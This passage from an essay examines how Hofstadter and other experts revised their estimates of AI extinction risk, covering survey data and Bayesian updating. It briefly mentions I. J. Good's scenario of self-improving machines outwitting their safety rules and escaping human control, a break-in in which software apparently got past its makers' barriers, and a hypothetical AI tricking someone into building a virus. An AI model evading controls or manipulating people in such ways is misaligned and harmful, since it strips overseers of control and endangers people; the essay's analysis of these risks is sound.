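The same article covers an essay he published in The Atlantic that July. A reader had sent him a text in which GPT-4, writing as Hofstadter, explained why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter called the text a travesty. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) quotes his verdict that large language models are "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they flood the world with fakery. He warned that they would undermine the very nature of truth if enough people treated them as reliable authorities.

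The essay and the interview are so different in tone that one LessWrong commenter wondered whether the interview was a deepfake. Hofstadter warns in the essay that people will trust machines that don't deserve it, a present harm that Marcus had been warning about for years. In the interview, he fears that machines will deserve more respect than people do. Both dangers could be real, since a system that writes bad prose today can have brilliant successors. But someone who read only the essay would not guess that Hofstadter had just credited these systems with a degree of thought.

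### From surpassed to endangered

Hofstadter's evidence is mostly about whether machines will surpass people. It takes several further claims to show that people would then be in danger.

| Claim | What he offers in support |
|---|---|
| Machines will soon be far more intelligent than people | Their rapid progress, their speed and knowledge, and his own failed forecasts |
| They will have aims of their own, or acquire power in some other way | The suggestion that they may become selves, but nothing about aims or power |
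| What they do will be bad for people | The comparison with cockroaches |
| People won't stop them in time | AI's momentum, and his remark that we may already have "set the forest on fire" |

Hofstadter's best-supported claim is the one about intelligence. He underestimated machines at chess, music and language. A failed forecast doesn't usually show that the opposite is true, but someone who keeps erring in the same direction has good reason to correct for it.

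Hofstadter disagrees with Jerry Kaplan, who says there is no "they" to come for us. Hofstadter thinks there may soon be one. But a machine with a self wouldn't necessarily have dangerous aims, and could be content to prove theorems. Hofstadter doesn't explain how superior intelligence would lead to human deaths. The mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s and later came to fear it, offered a fuller argument. According to New Statesman (2023), Good didn't expect machines to be hostile. He thought that as they improved themselves they would amend their own programming, weaken or outwit the rules meant to keep them friendly, and escape human control. They might then destroy people inadvertently. One can dispute this, for instance by asking why a machine would weaken rules it had been built to value.

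Hofstadter's comparison to cockroaches is surprisingly hopeful, because cockroaches are doing well even though people are vastly more intelligent and kill them on sight. They are small, breed quickly and live on our leftovers. A LessWrong commenter suggested the megatherium instead, a giant ground sloth that died out after people with spears reached South America. People were far more intelligent than both animals, so the gap in intelligence can't explain why only one survived. It matters more whether the stronger species hunts the weaker one or needs the same land, and Hofstadter doesn't say what machines would want from us.

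Being surpassed could be an existential catastrophe even if everybody lived, because people might permanently lose control of their future. Whether being surpassed would be a loss at all depends partly on a question Hofstadter raised in an essay in about 1993, "Who will be we, in 2493?" He asked whether intelligent machines descended from our work would count as "us", as our great-great-grandchildren do. If they would, being surpassed is more like having cleverer descendants than being conquered. He told Kim that handing over to such successors might be all right if it took hundreds of years, so his objection is largely to the speed.

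### Has he taken it back?

Hofstadter was still afraid in June 2025. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, Horgan (2025) asked whether ChatGPT still scared the daylights out of him, as he had told Brooks. Hofstadter said that it did, as did all of today's AI. He compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and steps on the accelerator for fun. He thought a singularity was "very possible". He had already changed the year in his essay's title from 2493 to 2093, and now wondered whether it should be 2033.

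A few weeks later Hofstadter sounded much more sceptical. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Marcus published a letter Hofstadter had written to someone who believed that chatbots were becoming conscious. Hofstadter wrote that the chatbot passages he had been sent were like regurgitated science fiction and contained nothing resembling "genuine thinking". He also warned about the Eliza effect, the tendency to see a mind behind fluent software. One of Marcus's readers was relieved and took the letter as a correction of the Brooks column. It does soften what Hofstadter had said about machine minds, but he was judging particular passages and didn't discuss danger.

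In May 2026, he combined the two attitudes in a paper for a Royal Society journal, "Is there an 'I' in AI?" The blogger kwnorton quotes it extensively in *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*, an essay written with the help of AI. Hofstadter had asked a model how to stack a book, a laptop, nine eggs, a bottle and a nail. It gave a sensible answer, then added that the upright nail's sharp tip would stop it from rolling off. Mitchell got another model to propose balancing a full glass of water on a marshmallow. Such blunders make Hofstadter doubt that these systems have concepts at all, which he finds "a huge relief". Even so, he suspects that a machine with a real "I" will arrive fairly soon, perhaps by 2033, and calls that "a day to greatly fear".

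His relief shows how much his fear depends on machines having minds. He is afraid of being superseded, so a stupid mistake about a nail reassures him. Marcus sees the same kind of blunder and worries about what happens when somebody puts the system in charge of a hospital. Someone afraid of being killed by AI can take comfort in such a mistake only if the system has no access to anything dangerous.

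### Hofstadter on the five points

Hofstadter's estimate of the timing has changed most, from hundreds of years to perhaps five or twenty, and later to a suspected date of 2033. The worst outcome he considers is also graver. In 2014 he spoke of people becoming relics, and in 2023 he added that AI might destroy them. He has called that conceivable but has never said how likely it is.

Hofstadter says that fakery threatens the truth and that superior machines push people into the background, but he hasn't explained how they would kill anyone. He has also said little about remedies. When Kim asked what people could learn from the discovery of fire, Hofstadter's example of an earlier invention as frightening as AI, he suggested caution, then said it might already be too late. He hasn't called for a law or a pause in any of these interviews and essays, and his name isn't among the first two hundred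 on the 2023 extinction statement. The comparison to a driver in fog implies that AI development should slow down, but he told Horgan that its momentum seems unstoppable.

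## How other experts' estimates moved, and what evidence should change a verdict

Hofstadter became frightened when his forecast for superhuman AI moved closer, and Walsh did not. It isn't obvious which of them reacted badly. Comparing the six authors with other experts helps a little, but a whole profession can overreact to news or ignore it. We also need a fair standard, such as that a verdict should move as far as the new evidence justifies, given what the author expected beforehand. So ChatGPT could be a good reason for one author to change a verdict and hardly any reason for another.

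### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, whose 2022 survey Mitchell criticised, questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in the first three rounds were identical, so readers can see how opinion moved.

The organisers' most quoted question was how likely AI progress was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline and includes futures in which everybody survives but people lose control for good. Their question about human-level AI was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

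| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The 2022 survey round finished before ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the next round, which recruited from six leading conferences and journals instead of two. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* gives that round's response rate. Results from the December 2024 round weren't published until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and then removed people they had invited by mistake.

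The expected date moved before the median chance of extinction did. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and had barely changed by 2022, but it came forward by twelve years in the fourteen months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The median chance of extinction stayed at 5 per cent over that period and rose only in the following round, when the date moved by only five years.

The extinction question has no deadline, so someone who expects the same machines sooner has no reason to change their answer, unless having less time to prepare makes the machines more dangerous. Anna Berg, the invented roboticist who came to expect AGI sooner but still thought it had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, could have given the same answer in every round.

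The mean answer rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent in 2024, so it would also be wrong to say that researchers became twice as worried, even though the median doubled from 5 to 10. A median can jump when people answer in round numbers, and this one barely reached 10. Portfolio reports that 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents, across three versions of the question, answered 10 per cent or more. If two dozen of those people had picked a lower number, the median would have fallen, perhaps to 5.

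The median also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, points out that the middle 90 per cent of answers in 2023 ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Each round recruited a new sample, so some of the movement may reflect who replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in 2024, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looks for people to survey.

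The dates are also less reliable than they seem. In the 2024 round, researchers expected machines to be better and cheaper at every task by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. An occupation is presumably a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The organisers don't know why they are 56 years apart, but the change of wording moved the forecast several times further than ChatGPT did.

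Scientific American reported a complaint that framing questions around extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it. Portfolio mentions some support for this from a study by other investigators, who asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main one. Portfolio correctly replies that someone can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more about other things from day to day, though that is easier to believe of a one-in-a-thousand risk than of a one-in-ten risk. Many of the 10 per cent estimates may be quick answers to a strange question, which the same people would raise or lower after an hour's thought.

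The risks that most worried researchers in 2024 would be familiar to readers of Marcus or Walsh. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information and 77 per cent about the manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46 per cent about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

Researchers were almost evenly split on which pace of development over the next five years made them most hopeful, with 34 per cent choosing a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one, although 72 per cent wanted more safety research. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have hardened after the break-in at Hugging Face, but the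 two results don't establish a trend, because preferring a slower pace isn't quite the same as supporting a halt.

### A panel that separates fast progress from slow

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 forecasting tournament, now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round from 19 May to 10 June 2026, just before the Hugging Face break-in. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period, first assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

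| AI kills over 10% of humanity by | Slow progress (median expert) | Rapid progress (median expert) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of mass death by 2100 at 12 per cent without any assumption about progress, which is higher than either of the 2026 figures. These figures don't support the claim that experts have become much more afraid of mass death since ChatGPT. They also don't prove that experts have become less afraid, because the 2022 group was made up of different people, an unusually large share of whom had links to effective altruism.

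The panel's other answers show that forecasters can put low odds on the very worst outcomes and still worry considerably about AI. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters, who were less worried than the experts about extinction in 2022, gave 70 per cent. Some panellists expected such warning events to prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

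A few insiders have given much higher figures for extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50 per cent with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving gave his figure in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which admits that it recruited people through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some well-informed people are very frightened, but they don't show how many are.

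Estimates also lose value as evidence when people copy them from each other. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of models between 3.5 and 15.8, a far narrower range than human researchers gave. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. Their answers should not be counted as 241 independent estimates. Human experts are more independent, but not fully so when they read the same books and quote the same surveys.

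### Turning evidence into a new probability

Bayesian updating, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is a rule for changing a probability when evidence comes in. It is simplest with odds, so that a probability of 1 per cent becomes odds of 1 to 99:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

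Gary Marcus put the chance of extinction at "maybe 3%" in July 2025, after a week of alarming news about xAI. He had previously given no number of his own, only the phrase "vanishingly unlikely". If his earlier estimate had been 1 per cent, his odds would have risen from 1/99 (0.0101) to 3/97 (0.0309), a factor of about 3.06. That would imply the news was roughly three times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't.

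Suppose that 100 of 10,000 possible futures end in extinction, and that a leading AI company behaves this recklessly in 60 of those 100 and in 1,980 of the other 9,900. When Marcus sees the news, he learns that he is in one of the 2,040 reckless futures. Sixty of those end in extinction, so his estimate should rise from 1 per cent to just under 3 per cent. If recklessness were equally common in futures with and without extinction, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and he should have stayed at 1 per cent, however much the news upset him.

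A likelihood ratio of three seems plausible for that week. But "vanishingly unlikely" sounds like less than 1 per cent. To get to 3 per cent from 0.1 per cent, Marcus would have needed a ratio of about 31, and from 0.01 per cent, about 309. It's hard to believe that reckless companies are thirty times rarer in histories that end well. So if his earlier estimate was that small, the news alone can't justify the change, and he must partly have been correcting a mistake. That would fit with him noticing a route he had overlooked. Bayes's rule only works for possibilities someone has thought of, so he couldn't have used it to calculate how much to add for one he had missed.

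### Alarm that an author could have foreseen

In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that many people who hadn't worried about AI became much more worried after trying a new model. This makes sense if the model was better than they expected, but he argues that anyone who had expected it to be that good should have been worried already.

He illustrates this with GPT-6, which was hypothetical at the time. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly clever. They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50 per cent if it is, and at 10 per cent if it isn't. Their estimate before GPT-6 arrives should then be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 per cent. But it's hard to imagine beforehand how frightening the machine will be, so people tend to say something like 10 or 20 per cent and jump to 50 when they see it, although they have learned little they didn't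 expect.

The likely direction of a change can still be predictable. In another of Carlsmith's examples, somebody in a boat thinks there's an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10 per cent chance that any waterfall is big enough to be fatal. The risk of death is therefore 8 per cent. A mile downstream there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. Most likely there will be no sign and the estimated risk will rise to 10 per cent, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it will drop to zero. The average of the possible future estimates, weighted by probability, is still 8 per cent.

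An author who expects AGI but thinks it probably harmless is in much the same position, and can reasonably expect to become slightly more worried as AGI gets closer. But nobody should think it more than 50 per cent likely that their estimate will double, or more than 10 per cent likely that it will rise tenfold, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be higher than their current one.

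Suppose two popular writers both think that extinction has a 10 per cent chance if machines can converse fluently by 2025, and a 0.5 per cent chance if they can't. One is sceptical about progress and gives fluent machines a 5 per cent chance, while the other gives them 90 per cent. Before ChatGPT, the sceptic's overall estimate of extinction risk should be about 1 per cent, and the other writer's about 9 per cent. Afterwards, both should say 10 per cent. The sceptic's tenfold increase is justified by the evidence, even though it may look like a dramatic conversion. If the other writer had published an estimate of 1 per cent before ChatGPT and then raised it to 10, the mistake would have been the estimate in the first book.

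Hofstadter and Kaplan had both been sceptical about progress. Hofstadter had expected capable machines to take hundreds of years, and Kaplan saw no path to general intelligence, so it would be reasonable for either to change his view of the risk a lot. Kaplan's view stayed the same, which is consistent only if he had always thought capable machines would be nearly as safe as feeble ones. Walsh had expected superhuman machines by the 2050s since at least 2016, so ChatGPT gave him much less reason to revise his view. If its arrival had suddenly terrified him, a reader could fairly have asked why he wasn't already terrified when he made that forecast.

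Carlsmith applied this test to his own estimates, and they failed it. In 2021 he had put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance that the dangerous kind of system would exist by then at 65 per cent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a risk of about 8 per cent if such systems exist, which implied that on seeing machines cleverer than people he would be about 92 per cent sure that things would be fine. He realised that he would be far more scared than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

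Expecting to be frightened later isn't always a reason to worry now. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once the plane takes off but shouldn't raise their estimate while on the ground. It is a judgement call whether alarm at a new model is more like that phobia or more like a soldier's realistic fear on first seeing a battlefield. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more.

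Holding popular authors to this arithmetic is also somewhat artificial. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubted that anybody has well-defined probabilities for every possible future, and Carlsmith largely agrees. He thinks that if an old estimate was too low, it's better to say "oops" and correct it than to stay near it to be consistent.

### Why a steady verdict can be reasonable

This arithmetic depends on how strongly a better language model is linked to extinction, and there's a respectable case that the link is very weak. Fluent machines would appear on the way to almost any future with advanced AI, including those in which it cures diseases and kills nobody. ChatGPT is evidence against futures in which AI never becomes advanced, and because those are the safest ones, the estimated risk should rise somewhat. But an author who already thought advanced AI was 80 per cent likely can raise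 the estimate by at most a quarter for this reason, just as the risk in the boat rises from 8 to 10 per cent.

Causing human extinction would also take much more than fluency, and a chatbot's skill at writing essays is almost no evidence that it could make a killer virus. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making such a virus is like building with Lego without the instructions. He said the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right, and the whole thing collapses if one piece is out of place. Otherwise, he said, designing drugs would be easy.

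Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, finds it easy to imagine a much cleverer AI tricking a person into building the virus. Language models matter most at this step, since tricking people is largely a matter of language. But the person in the laboratory would still face Xing's problem. The expert panel's median risk estimate was five times higher with rapid progress than with slow, so the experts think capability matters. Yet they thought a catastrophe by 2100 was unlikely even if machines rivalled the best people at everything.

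Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and now leads AI science at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, so that evidence can prove or disprove them. Forecasts of extinction are vulnerable to this objection, because the people who make them rarely lower their estimates after a year without a dangerous incident. Carlsmith, who is much more worried than Khlaaf, recalls someone saying in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for worrying more but only theoretical ones for worrying less. Carlsmith responded that evidence doesn't work like that. If a dangerous incident would raise the estimate, the absence of one has to lower it, at least a little.

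The same rule applies to authors who stay calm. An author who isn't alarmed by fluent chatbots should be able to say what would be more alarming. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, is better evidence than fluency, because software is more likely to get past its makers' barriers if AI is hard to control than if it's easy. Forecasters who count on warning events to prompt new safeguards should reconsider if a disaster kills thousands of people and none follow.
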